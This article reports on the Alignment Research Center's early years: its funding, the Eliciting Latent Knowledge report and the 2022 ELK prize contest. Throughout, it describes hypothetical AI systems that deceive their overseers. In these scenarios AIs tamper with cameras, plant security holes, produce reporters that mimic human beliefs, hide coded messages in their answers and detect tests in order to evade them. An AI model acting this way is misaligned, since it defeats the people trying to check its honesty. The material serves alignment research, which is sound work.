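# The Alignment Research Center in 2021 and 2022: its founding, Eliciting Latent Knowledge and the first evaluations

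## Why Paul Christiano founded ARC and how it worked

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, California. Paul Christiano founded it in April 2021, three months after leaving the AI company OpenAI, to work on making AI systems try to do what people want. Its first large publication, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), was about how to train a model to report honestly what it knows, including facts that people cannot check. ARC ran a prize contest on this problem in early 2022. That year Beth Barnes also started a second team at ARC to test whether AI models could gain resources or spread without human help.

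### Intent alignment and the limits of human feedback

ARC studies what Christiano calls intent alignment. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about catastrophic risk from AI, he defined an aligned system as one that is "trying to do what you want it to do". This definition concerns the system's aims, not its competence, so an assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes its owner wants them is still aligned. Christiano treats such mistakes as a separate and less urgent problem. ARC explains on its website that it concentrates on intent because its researchers expect present machine learning techniques to produce severe misalignment if developers scale them up far enough, and because powerful models could do harm by manipulating and deceiving people.

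Developers commonly train models with human feedback, a method Christiano had helped develop. People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. The method depends on raters being able to tell good results from bad ones.

*My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021) describes a simple system that could fool the people who evaluate its plans. An AI observes the world through cameras and controls some machinery. One model predicts what the cameras will show after a given sequence of actions. People score the predicted videos, another model learns their scores, and the AI searches for the plan whose video would score highest. If the predictive model understands the world better than the raters do, some plans will gather influence in ways that no rater can see and use it to tamper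 with the cameras. The faked footage can look better than any real outcome, so the AI chooses a plan that produces it.

Christiano added details to the story to see whether it was coherent. An AI that designs a computing cluster might choose configuration settings with security holes that nobody notices, send an email that looks harmless but enlists an outside attacker, and so corrupt the benchmarks engineers use to measure the cluster. He thought such failures were fairly likely eventually, though far from certain and perhaps a long way off.

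### Debate, amplification and what they left over

At OpenAI, Christiano had worked on two ways of using AI to help the raters. One was debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person picks the winner. The hope is that an honest debater can expose a false claim that the person would have missed alone.

In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of an AI system and combines the answers. Developers train a new model to reproduce the combined result, then repeat the process with the stronger model. Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, told AXRP (2021) that the two ideas were closely related. Hubinger (2020) counted both among the major contenders in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*.

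Until about mid-2017, Christiano thought that something like amplification might work without many big changes. The difficulty he later considered fundamental affects both amplification and debate. Suppose an AI learns how the physical world works by fitting a model to a huge amount of video. The model can then predict events that no camera shows, such as what code a distant computer is running, and those predictions are commercially valuable. But the search that found the model used far more computation than the AI can do when it answers a question, and produced far too many intermediate results to store. So nobody can split that search into pieces for assistants to check or debaters to argue about.

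If the developers refuse to use the model, competitors overtake them. If they use it, the AI may find a plan in which off-screen computers hack the cameras, and the raters cannot find out what is happening off-screen. Christiano and colleagues concluded that debate and amplification would not solve ELK even if researchers overcame every other objection to them. They based this conclusion on an argument about how a future system might work, and Christiano offered no experiment to support it.

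### The founding, the first staff and the money

Christiano (2021) made ARC public on 27 April 2021 in *Announcing the alignment research center*. He had left OpenAI at the end of January and had since spent his time on planning, some theory, logistics and time off. He was still ARC's only member. He wanted to build a small team for theoretical work, and later to implement the resulting techniques, help AI companies adopt them, and do some forecasting and strategy. He saw a good chance of big improvements in alignment within a few years, and a good chance that leading laboratories would adopt them. To persuade the laboratories, he planned to publish the ideas, talk to people who worked there, consult for them, and advise those who were pressing them to take alignment seriously.

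In the comments under *My research methodology*, Christiano wrote that he had stopped doing theory for a while to help get applied work going, and was now returning to it for a variety of reasons. He denied that founding ARC was a verdict on the methods he had worked on at OpenAI, and said his reasons did not include a belief that the algorithms were unready.

By mid-December 2021 the research staff had grown to two, Christiano and Mark Xu. *ARC is hiring!* invited applications for one or two more positions in early 2022, paying $150,000 to $400,000 a year. Applicants needed no research background. ARC mainly wanted people who were excited about proposing algorithms and counterexamples like those in the ELK report.

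The first grant to ARC on public record was $265,000 for general support, recommended by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy dates it to March 2022, eleven months after the announcement. A second grant, of $1,250,000 over two years, followed in November 2022, according to Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center* (2022).

ARC also received $1.25 million in 2022 from the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed that November. ARC wrote in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money morally, if not legally, belonged to the exchange's customers or creditors. It had not spent most of the grant and other supporters were willing to fill the gap, so it set the full sum aside. According to a 2024 update, ARC has returned the grant to the bankruptcy estate, minus legal and administrative expenses. Open Philanthropy's November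 grant was for the same amount, but Open Philanthropy described it only as general support.

Ajeya Cotra, the second author of the ELK report, worked at Open Philanthropy, which funded ARC. Christiano and colleagues disclose her employment in the report's first footnote and add that she collaborated extensively on the writing. The report came out about three months before Open Philanthropy's first grant to ARC. Her ties to both organizations make the grants weak evidence of what a disinterested outsider thought of ARC's research, though they don't show that either side acted improperly.

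### The builder and the breaker

Christiano wanted a training method for which nobody could tell a plausible story where the AI ends up strategically deceiving people and resisting correction. ARC therefore rejected a training strategy as soon as it found one plausible way it could fail. It also rejected methods that were uncompetitive, meaning that developers who used them would fall behind those who did not.

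Christiano and colleagues present the process as a game between a builder, who proposes strategies, and a breaker, who tries to defeat them. One person can play both parts. The camera system described earlier shows how a round goes:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy. Here, the AI searches for plans whose predicted videos people rate highly.
2. The breaker describes a test case, a possible world in which the strategy might fail. The predictive model understands events that the raters cannot follow.
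3. The builder says what the trained system should do in that world. It should choose plans with good results.
4. The breaker describes a bad system that the same training could produce. This one chooses plans with good-looking videos, and it earns ratings at least as high.
5. The builder may reply that the case is implausible. The builder can ask for more detail, look for contradictions, or argue that training would produce the wanted system after all.

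If the reply succeeds, the breaker has to find another case; otherwise the builder needs a new strategy, though the builder can often revise the desired behaviour first. The game can end with a method that looks sound on paper and is ready for experiments, or with a case that defeats every method anyone can think of and casts doubt on whether a solution exists. Christiano counted the second result as a kind of success too.

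Most rounds stay informal. The builder starts with a loose idea, and the breaker tries to defeat every version of it at once. The builder supplies details only if that proves hard. Either player must be able to be more precise on request, much as a mathematician leaves out steps of a proof that could be written in full.

One of Christiano's own examples shows why the builder's reply matters. It concerns imitative generalisation, a proposal meant to fix the weakness in amplification. Developers search for a model of the world, *z*, that people find plausible and can use to predict the data, instead of letting training find a model that no human understands. Roughly, they look for the *z* that maximises P(*z*) × P(data | *z*), where P(*z*) is the model's plausibility and P(data | *z*) is how well it predicts the data.

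The breaker imagines an AI that predicts everything by simulating atoms and reading the data off the simulation. Suppose we add to *z* a fact *f* that connects the atoms to something people care about, such as whether a camera shows the truth. The data were already predictable, so P(data | *z*, *f*) equals P(data | *z*). But P(*z*, *f*) can't be higher than P(*z*), and will usually be lower. So nothing in the search favors including the one fact that people need.

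The builder can reasonably object that the computer is part of the world it would have to simulate, and no computer can run a detailed atomic simulation that includes itself. The story is therefore contradictory and no longer counts against imitative generalisation. The breaker then changes the story so that the AI reasons partly in shortcuts, but still in terms that are lower-level than human ones, or simply alien. The new story raises the same difficulty without an obvious contradiction. Christiano judged that this version could probably happen and returned to improving or replacing the method.

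### Why the worst case, and what it might throw away

Christiano and colleagues wanted this strictness largely because they feared that a method that works on AI of roughly human ability might fail soon afterwards, before anyone could develop another. Any method that relies on AI being unable to outwit people has this weakness. Warning signs might be faint until the danger was close, and rapid progress in AI would leave less time to respond.

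They also hoped that the harder goal might be quicker to pursue. Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail takes much less time than learning how it behaves in practice, and researchers don't have to wait for an experiment. They can also use toy cases, because a method that should always work should work there too. In *My research methodology*, Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 per cent.

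This rule may lead ARC to discard methods that would have worked, because it excludes a strategy even if the strategy fails only in a contrived situation that never arises. Many of the failure stories involve networks that do something simple, such as deducing facts from a fixed list of axioms, which real networks do not do. Christiano replied that capable networks, however messy, will probably contain steps that resemble deduction or the modelling of physics. He doubted that a method which fails on simple reasoning would succeed on complicated reasoning, and he knew of no proposal that relied on the complexity to work.

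That is a reason to take simple counterexamples seriously, but it doesn't show how likely a given failure is, which a developer choosing between two imperfect methods needs to know. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter, and he wanted theoretical and empirical work to proceed in parallel. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" did not claim that its method was necessary for aligning powerful AI.

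The standard for a "plausible" failure story remained loose. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who liked the general approach, asked how Christiano decided that a story was good enough to justify looking for a new algorithm. Shah thought critics of amplification had made much the same objection years before Christiano acted on it. Christiano answered that he treated a story as plausible until someone showed otherwise. He pointed to early cryptography, where researchers told informal stories about how an eavesdropper might learn a secret, before the field had exact definitions of security. He also admitted that feasibility was among his biggest concerns about the approach.

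### An early review for donors

Larks, a pseudonymous writer who had compared AI safety organisations for donors every year since 2016, included ARC in the review of 23 December 2021. Larks usually weighed an organisation's research output against its budget, and its reserves against its planned spending, but had no such figures for ARC and reported only that it was hiring and was not looking for donations. In the same review, Larks reported that Ought, another small research group, spent $1.4 million in 2021 and had enough funds for about 1.9 years.

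Larks summarised three blog posts by Christiano and gave no overall rating of the output. One post proposed ways to train a model to give true answers instead of the answers people would give, and Larks did not quite understand its second step. Another was a story about gradual loss of control to AI, and Larks could not see how the ending, in which the AI systems shut off the cameras, fitted with the rest. Larks donated that year to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individual researchers among others.

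The review covered work from 1 December 2020 to 30 November 2021, so it excluded the ELK report. Larks applied such limits strictly, and held over the AI company Anthropic's first publication because it missed the window by a day. One line directed readers to ARC's work on matching human and AI ways of describing the world, a central theme of the ELK report, but the review did not assess that work. Donors who relied on the review could judge ARC only by three blog posts, one of them older than ARC's announcement.

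## The December 2021 report on Eliciting Latent Knowledge

The ELK report restates the camera problem as a story about the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. The building has a camera and more sensors and mechanical controls than its owners can operate, so they train an AI to do it. Like the AI in Christiano's earlier story, this one chooses plans by how good their predicted videos look to people. The report calls the model that predicts the videos the "predictor".

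One plan might stop a thief, while another might let the thief swap the diamond for a fake or hang a picture of it in front of the camera, and the predicted videos for both plans could look identical. Extra cameras would make cheating harder, but a capable enough AI might find a plan that fools them all. Christiano and colleagues also thought it needlessly dangerous for people to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI.

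"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is about getting information from the predictor that the camera doesn't show. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond after a thief has tampered with the camera, its calculation must include the tampering. The developers add a second output to the network, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train the reporter on situations that people fully understand, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and tampers only in obvious ways. They hope it will also answer honestly in situations that people don't understand.

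### Why two different reporters get the same score

To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram in which each node stands for a variable, such as the voltage on a wire or the diamond's location, and arrows show which variables depend on which. Anyone who knows the values of some nodes can work out probabilities for the rest. The predictor fills in the first part of the video and the actions, then infers everything else, including the second part of the video. People have a different net, and they infer the rest of its nodes after watching the whole video and looking at the actions.

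The developers want the reporter to be a direct translator, which computes each node of the human net from nodes of the predictor's net. For example, the predictor might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there, while a person has a single node for the diamond, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The translator would use the predictor's nodes to locate the diamond, then choose the matching value for the person's node.

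The unwanted reporter is the human simulator. It takes only the actions and the video from the predictor's net and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

A hypothetical example shows why training may not separate them. In it, the question is whether the diamond is in the room at the end of the clip.

| Clip | What happened | What the video shows | Label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
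|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | Nobody came | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training 2 | A thief took the diamond openly | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| Training 3 | A thief taped a photograph over the lens and took the diamond | A crooked photograph | No | No | No |
| In use | A thief took the diamond and fed the camera a perfect fake | The diamond | None | No | Yes |

If each wrong answer adds one point to the loss, both reporters finish training with a loss of zero, and nothing in the data favours the translator. Mistakes in the labels would favour the simulator. Had the person been fooled by the photograph and answered "yes" for the third clip, the translator's loss would have been one and the simulator's zero. The report mostly sets such errors aside. It suggests several ways to reduce them, such as penalising only answers that a person is confident are wrong, and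 the two reporters tie even when every label is right.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a formal version of this argument. It considers an evaluator who gives correct feedback throughout training but would make mistakes in some situation outside it. If the training method doesn't favor any one of the systems that perform optimally in training, it may produce one that reproduces the evaluator's judgments instead of an honest one. The proof assumes that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the problem does not depend on the AI having alien concepts. The proof doesn't show how often training would go wrong, and it doesn't cover methods that favor one equally successful system over another.

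Christiano and colleagues accepted that real networks are unlikely to reason by inference in one large Bayes net. They defended the simplification much as Christiano had defended simple failure stories, on the grounds that a Bayes net is a plausible way to reason about some things some of the time. They had also tried other simple cases and found similar counterexamples. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* mentions one such case, in which the AI makes deductions from premises that a neural network generates. They thought the messiness of real networks might delay the problem. A method that worked for Bayes nets of up to a billion parameters might work for real networks of up to a trillion, because most of a real network's parameters would not describe a single model of the world.

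This defence applies more to the AI than to the people. A reader of the announcement post, *ARC's first technical report*, asked why a Bayes net was a reasonable model of human reasoning. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* acknowledges in a footnote that it isn't, and says without further argument that a realistic model would give the same picture.

### Better labels

The problem comes from labels by people who can see only the video and the actions, so the builder looks for a labeler who knows more. One candidate is a trusted person who operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the result. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits 9. An observer checks 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that copies the observer now gives wrong answers in training, and the direct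 translator does better.

The breaker answers with a more thorough simulator, which makes the best inferences it can within the human Bayes net. It checks all hundred weaknesses, so it finds number 9. It misses the operator's tampering only when the predictor has missed it too, and then the translator also gets the answer wrong, so the two reporters again perform equally well. Their answers differ later, when the AI uses an attack that no person could think of, perhaps one that corrupts memory through some property of transistors that people don't understand.

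AI assistants could help people learn about transistors faster by running experiments and explaining the results. Christiano and colleagues assume that debate, amplification or a similar method makes these assistants honest, but argue that training a network to predict may still be a more efficient way to gain knowledge than any process people can follow. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, could take far less computation to train than a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. ARC wanted a solution that needs only a little more computation than the unsafe system, and the assistants may reach that limit before they have taught people everything the predictor has learned. A model that simulates these better-informed people would then still pass training and fail later.

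Imitative generalisation is meant to close this gap. Developers would search for the change to the human Bayes net that lets people make the best predictions. Ideally, the new net would add facts about transistors and keep familiar nodes such as "diamond" and "robber". In the worst case, the net that predicts best has no such nodes, and people could predict the video very well but still not know whether the diamond was in the room.

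The problem may still be solvable, because people could study how the new net produces its predictions, which might be much quicker than discovering the net. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code of a simulation that contains our world. Once somebody found which parts of the code corresponded to everyday objects, the match might be obvious. But they had no general account of how people would recognise the right match, and a search for any mapping that gives good answers could again produce the human simulator.

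### Ontology identification

Christiano and colleagues called this remaining problem ontology identification, which means finding the parts of an AI's model of the world that correspond to the concepts people use. A mismatch is easiest to picture when people think about solid objects and the AI models atoms, but the researchers considered such a clean difference unlikely. An AI might instead forecast events from social patterns without representing what individual people believe. They worried most about a mismatch too messy for people to describe in terms of levels or abstractions. They pointed out that large language models already contain much computation that nobody can interpret.

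They presented the problem as one that others had already studied, and gave much of the credit to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older AI safety organisation. The earliest account they knew of was de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). De Blanc imagines an AI that uses classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. When the AI adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it is no longer obvious what its goal means.

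De Blanc proposed finding mappings in both directions between the old model and the new one, chosen so that each model can reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. In a small test, an AI's goal was to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor, which had four positions in its old model and five in its new one. The best of ten runs matched the old right-hand end to the new one, as a person would.

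Christiano and colleagues thought this method would fail on the SmartVault. Suppose a thief has taken the diamond and made the sensor readings look exactly as they do when it is safe. A mapping from this state to the human concept "the diamond is safe" reproduces everything a person expects to observe, so the method would select it over the true answer.

Christiano and colleagues also describe the question in John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* as essentially equivalent to ontology identification. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures from two possible worlds, one of which has a hidden genocide. The pictures don't show the genocide, so the person ranks the worlds about equally, although they would much prefer the one without it. Christiano and colleagues say that Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger" contains essentially the same counterexample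 as their human simulator. They see their own contribution as stating the problem more precisely for networks trained by gradient descent (the standard method of adjusting a network step by step to reduce its loss) and listing possible approaches.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* says that ontology identification might be 50 per cent of the remaining difficulty of ELK, or only 5 per cent. A predictor might also train smaller models of its own or search for plans internally, and these processes could hold knowledge that the reporter cannot reach.

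### Penalties on the wrong reporter

If both reporters answer every training question correctly, the developers need some other reason for training to choose the translator. The report's second group of strategies adds a regularizer, a penalty that depends on how the reporter works. Training then minimises

question-answering loss + λ × penalty,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With the losses tied, the reporter with the lower penalty wins for any positive λ.

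A penalty on complexity should favour the translator over the simulator, but only while the predictor is small enough. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, while the translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model of human reasoning takes 50 million parameters and translation takes one parameter for every hundred in the predictor. With a predictor of 1 billion parameters, the translator needs only 10 million, so the penalty favours it. At 5 billion, the translator and simulator are the same size. At 100 billion, the translator needs 1 billion parameters, so training produces the simulator instead.

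The report works through a case in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. The people in this world see only the number of living cells in each large block, and think in terms of objects that move, flicker or stay still. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells in each object, while the simulator stores only how the objects behave. The description of behavior grows more slowly than the patterns as the objects get larger.

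The translator can take less computation time than the simulator because it reuses what the predictor has already computed, while the simulator has to work through the human net for every question. This advantage can also disappear as the predictor grows. If the predictor has 10 trillion nodes and an answer depends on a large share of them, even simple translation is slow. Training questions that require difficult reasoning may slow the simulator too, but they help the translator only if they are harder for the simulator. An encrypted message that neither reporter can decode gives the translator no advantage. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out a set of questions that would keep the translator faster, and they found this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier ones.

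**Dependence on late results.** The predictor computes the video last, after the events that cause it. The simulator needs the video, so the developers could penalize each reporter for all the computation behind the values it reads, as well as for its own. Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen rips much later. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, but the simulator also needs the predictor to work out whether the video will reveal it.

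This penalty fails against a thief who first alters the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. The predictor can then work out what people will believe before it works out whether the theft takes place. A bad reporter can save time by answering "yes" as soon as it finds either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. If that shortcut ever saves computation in training, the penalty rewards it.

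**Working with many predictors.** A translator is specific to one predictor. For example, it might check whether nodes 38 and 187 are equal, which would be meaningless in another predictor. The simulator reads only the actions and the video, so it works with any predictor that represents those in the same way. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter according to the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with. The deeper justification is that a description of how human concepts appear in the predictor also describes part of the predictor, so the translator's extra parameters are not wasted.

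But a simulator can avoid the penalty by working with only one predictor. It stores a description of that predictor, makes a quick check, and answers nonsense if the check fails. The description takes little space if the predictor is huge but follows from a few rules, as a simulation of atoms might. Christiano and colleagues did not regard this as fully settled, because a good predictor also has to describe the world's starting state, including the people in it, which is complicated.

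*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers checking a reporter's answers for inconsistencies across many situations. Suppose that an odd pattern of memory use makes tampering likely, and that people can notice the pattern but don't know what it does. When the pattern is present, the predictor gives a 49 per cent chance of tampering and a 1 per cent chance that the vault really stops the thief, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People who see a safe-looking diamond consider the two explanations equally likely. The simulator copies their judgement, so it gives each about 25 per cent. It gives only 0.5 per cent to both, although independent events with those probabilities would coincide about 6 per cent of the time. The translator's answers show no such gap, so a penalty on unexplained correlations should favour it.

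A bad reporter could adjust its answers to hide the correlations. It would need to identify where people's beliefs are wrong, but a model only twice the size of the human one might be enough for that, and using it could take far less computation than translating an enormous predictor. Christiano and colleagues called this argument "very far from watertight" and thought some consistency check might still work.

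Every penalty fails under the worst-case rule, but the counterexamples to them are weaker than the ones against better labels. Most require a predictor with just the right combination of size and structure, and nobody had shown that real predictors have it. If the authors had been given a powerful AI at short notice, they would have trained many reporters with different data and combinations of penalties, and treated a plan as unsafe if any of them reported tampering. A reporter that raises an alarm no person would have raised is probably not just copying people. They expected even this approach to fail on large models that carry out their own internal searches.

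The researchers were most excited about one of their vaguest approaches, which was to examine why a reporter's answers are consistent. The translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's model of the world is, while the simulator searches for a story that people would find consistent. The researchers had no definition of a "reason" that a training method could use to distinguish the two.

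### What narrow ELK leaves out

These counterexamples all concern what the report calls narrow ELK. To defeat a strategy, the breaker has to show that the AI understands the question, that its answer is clearly wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. Christiano and colleagues did not formally define knowledge and relied on human judgment. They argued that this was good enough for now, because the existing strategies failed in cases where nobody would dispute what the AI knew.

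The narrow problem excludes borderline cases and does not require the AI to teach people new concepts. A solution to ELK does not have to settle the philosophical question of when a gradually repaired chair stops being the same chair. But if someone replaces a chair with an identical one at 7:05, a solution should prevent the AI from falsely saying that the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it. The AI may leave some other events unreported. If tiny machines in Bob's brain make him say "7" when someone asks him for a random number, the AI may attribute his answer to chance, since people have no better explanation to compare it with. But if machines have replaced the part of his brain that remembers the capital of France, the AI must not say that he answered "Paris" because he learned it at school.

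Eliciting Latent Knowledge argues that there is a good chance that honest answers in clear-cut cases would be enough for safety. An AI that keeps people alive and well, and leaves them room to think, doesn't have to know what they ultimately want. Once it becomes unclear whether people are alive or healthy, something has already gone wrong, so the AI doesn't need to judge such cases correctly. The report sketches a procedure in which a person uses honest answers about the next 24 hours to choose which future version of themselves to trust with later decisions. That version chooses the next, and so on, until one is wise enough to judge the long-term results. The procedure depends on several assumptions, including that an AI can fairly easily keep people safe while it competes for resources on their behalf.

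Subtle manipulation is the most serious gap in this plan. Someone might watch a ten-second advertisement chosen by an AI that wants more paperclips, and decide five years later to devote their life to making them. Narrow ELK would not have to report anything wrong at any point. Christiano and colleagues suggested asking what the same person would have wanted after seeing other advertisements that seemed just as harmless. If almost none of those alternatives led to paperclips, the AI should not treat the new wish as a guide. This requires reliable answers about events that never happened, including what a rival AI might have done instead. Christiano and colleagues thought it fairly plausible that this would remain an open problem even after someone had solved narrow ELK.

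## The 2022 prize contest and where the research went next

ARC had a counterexample to every strategy in the ELK report, but its researchers thought they had explored only a small fraction of the possible strategies. In January and February 2022 they offered prizes to outsiders who could suggest others.

### The rules and the earliest proposals

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for proposed ELK training strategies, with a deadline of 15 February 2022. A proposal could fall short of solving ELK and still win at least $5,000 if ARC needed a counterexample it had not already listed to defeat it. The $50,000 prize was for a proposal that ARC had not considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to defeat. ARC suspected that better training data alone would not be enough, so it was most interested in strategies that penalised something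 about a reporter's structure. It also wanted to help people understand the problem, and offered feedback on rough outlines by email.

Some readers had sent in ideas before the contest began. ARC paid David Dalrymple $5,000, Ramana Kumar $3,000, John Maxwell $2,000 and Yonadav Shavit $1,000 for theirs, and added the relevant counterexamples to the list that new entries had to handle.

The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, which Christiano posted on 31 December 2021, discusses several of these early ideas. One was to leave some sensors out of the AI's prediction task and show their readings only to the people who label the data. But a human simulator could infer where the extra sensors were, predict their readings, and give the answer a person would reach from the full set.

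Another idea was to run experiments afterwards to detect tampering. But an AI asked to expose tampering might do new tampering of its own, which would make any vault look suspicious. Developers could count how many steps the AI needs to reach something suspicious, and distrust vaults where it needs few. Christiano supposes that 10*N* + 100 steps of tampering take *N* steps to undo. An AI that tampers for 200 steps is easy to catch, because 10 steps reveal the problem. If it tampers for 2,100 steps, revealing the problem takes 200, while tampering with an untouched vault could take little more than 100, so the heavily corrupted vault looks safer than the untouched one.

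### The results

ARC first judged the 30 proposals that 25 people had sent by mid-January, and awarded $70,000 for them. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists the largest award, $20,000, for Sam Marks. Holden Karnofsky's proposals would have earned $15,000, but he was ineligible because he was on ARC's board.

ARC received 197 proposals. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from March 2022, announced 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000. The total appears to include the first $70,000, since it covers the whole contest and the final list of winners names Marks and four others from the first round.

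### A reporter that is useful to a second AI

Sixteen of the winning entries used a second AI to test the reporter. The second AI uses the reporter's answers for some task, most often to guess the predictor's internal state. Training rewards the reporter when the second AI does well. The direct translator should help the second AI more than the human simulator does, because the translator's answers reveal thefts that the video hides.

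A reporter can cheat by hiding messages in its wording. For example, "yes" could stand for one fact about the predictor and "yes, it is" for another. ARC gave only honourable mentions to proposals that this trick defeated. Better proposals restricted the reporter to a few fixed answers and checked that its answers were consistent with one another.

These versions still fail if the reporter can hide its message in details that nothing else depends on. Suppose people ask 20 yes-or-no questions about the dark side of the moon. The reporter can give any combination of answers, which is enough to send any of about a million messages. Developers could drop such obviously irrelevant questions. But once tampering is possible, the video is no longer reliable evidence of what happened in the vault, so the reporter can also hide its message in its answers about the vault, including its answer about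 whether anyone tampered. ARC did not show that a reporter could always do this efficiently. The proposals won prizes because the counterexample depended on the extra pessimistic assumption that it could.

### A reporter whose answers change smoothly

Marks was the only winner to propose that a reporter's answers should change little when the world changes little. In a hypothetical series of thefts, a thief steals the diamond while raising a screen in front of the camera, and the screen shows a film of the diamond in its place. The screen takes one second to go up in the first theft, and the time halves with each later theft. By the tenth, it goes up between two frames of the video.

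| Attempt | Seconds to raise the screen | Can a viewer see it go up? | Translator: is the diamond there? | Simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | 0.5 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | 0.25 | Yes | No | No |
| 9 | 0.004 | Yes | No | No |
| 10 | 0.002 | No | No | Yes |

The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same, but the simulator's answer changes completely. Developers could look for pairs of situations in which the predictor's internal state is nearly identical and penalise a reporter that gives very different answers for the two.

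This works only if similar internal states represent similar situations. A predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, and adding "not" to a sentence would change its internal state only slightly but greatly change the situation described. The translator's answers would then have to change abruptly, while the simulator's might change more smoothly. Developers could try to make the predictor's representation more continuous, but the world also contains abrupt changes. A slight difference in a ball's momentum can put it in a very different place a few seconds later. ARC had not found any definition of continuity that reliably favoured the translator.

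### Imaginary changes to the predictor

Abram Demski's proposal tests the reporter with counterfactual questions. A person takes a case in which the diamond is safe and asks what would follow if it were gone. The training procedure finds the smallest change to the predictor's internal state that makes the reporter answer "gone", then recomputes everything in the predictor that depends on the change. The reporter answers further questions about the altered state, and the person judges whether the answers are plausible, knowing that the diamond is meant to be gone even if the video looks normal. A simulator that relies on the video lacks this information, so its answers may reveal that it is a simulator.

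ARC describes a reporter that would defeat this by detecting when it is being tested. The reporter checks one fixed part of the predictor's state. If that part looks normal, the reporter simulates a person as usual. If something has altered that part, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded note, such as "suppose the diamond is gone", and answers as a person would after reading it. Adding the note requires a much smaller change than revising everything the predictor represents about the vault. The search for the smallest change therefore selects the note, and the reporter's answers look plausible.

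Other families of proposals penalised reporters for using too many parts of the predictor, compressed the predictor's state before the reporter saw it, trained a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors, or had the predictor pass some of its work to a model that reasons in human terms.

### What ARC and the entrants learned

The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC, and several contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. But most explored approaches ARC had already considered, and the proposals were more alike than it had expected. Perhaps the report had already covered the most natural ideas, or entrants who learned about the problem from the report tended to think along the same lines. The prizes are a rough guide to quality, because ARC admitted that its standards differed slightly between the two halves of the contest and that many interesting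 submissions won nothing because they did not answer every listed counterexample.

The contest also introduced people to alignment research. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* had urged readers to enter and described theoretical work like ARC's as a way to find out how hard alignment might be. One entrant commented under the first-round results that the contest had led them into what seemed to be dead ends but had also taught them some basics of machine learning. Another participant, who had recently moved to Berkeley, remembered weekend retreats about ELK and discussions of it over lunch and dinner, and guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with the problem, and quite plausibly more than 500. A friend of theirs who came to Berkeley to work on ELK stayed in the field and later became a research resident at Anthropic.

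Jacob Hilton won $10,000 for one proposal and shared $5,000 with Holly Mandel for another. He later joined ARC, and *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) gives his position as vice-president of research. He might have joined without the contest, and participants' recollections can't show how many others would have entered the field anyway.

### Two outside criticisms

One critic, approaching ELK as a logician, argued that it reduces to one of two other problems. If developers want the reporter to tell the truth about the vault even when the predictor is wrong, they are trying to automate science. If they want to know what the predictor believes, they are trying to automate interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. The critic thought developers should want the second but would not get it by training the reporter on people's answers. Training could produce any dictionary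 between words and the predictor's representations that makes those answers true, even one that matches the word "diamond" to the representation of eggs. The critic suggested training the reporter to copy experts in interpretability instead.

The point about science does not apply to narrow ELK, which covers only what the model already knows. Christiano and colleagues give the example of people who think miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while the AI knows about viruses. The AI doesn't have to teach them about viruses. If ten people catch flu at a party, it should say that miasma was present, because something real made them ill together and "miasma" is their word for it. If someone instead poisoned everyone on the guest list, the AI should not blame miasma.

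The critic's point about dictionaries is harder to answer because it closely resembles ontology identification, which ARC had not solved. But the critic acknowledged that copying interpretability experts would not fully solve it either, since the reporter would also learn the experts' systematic mistakes.

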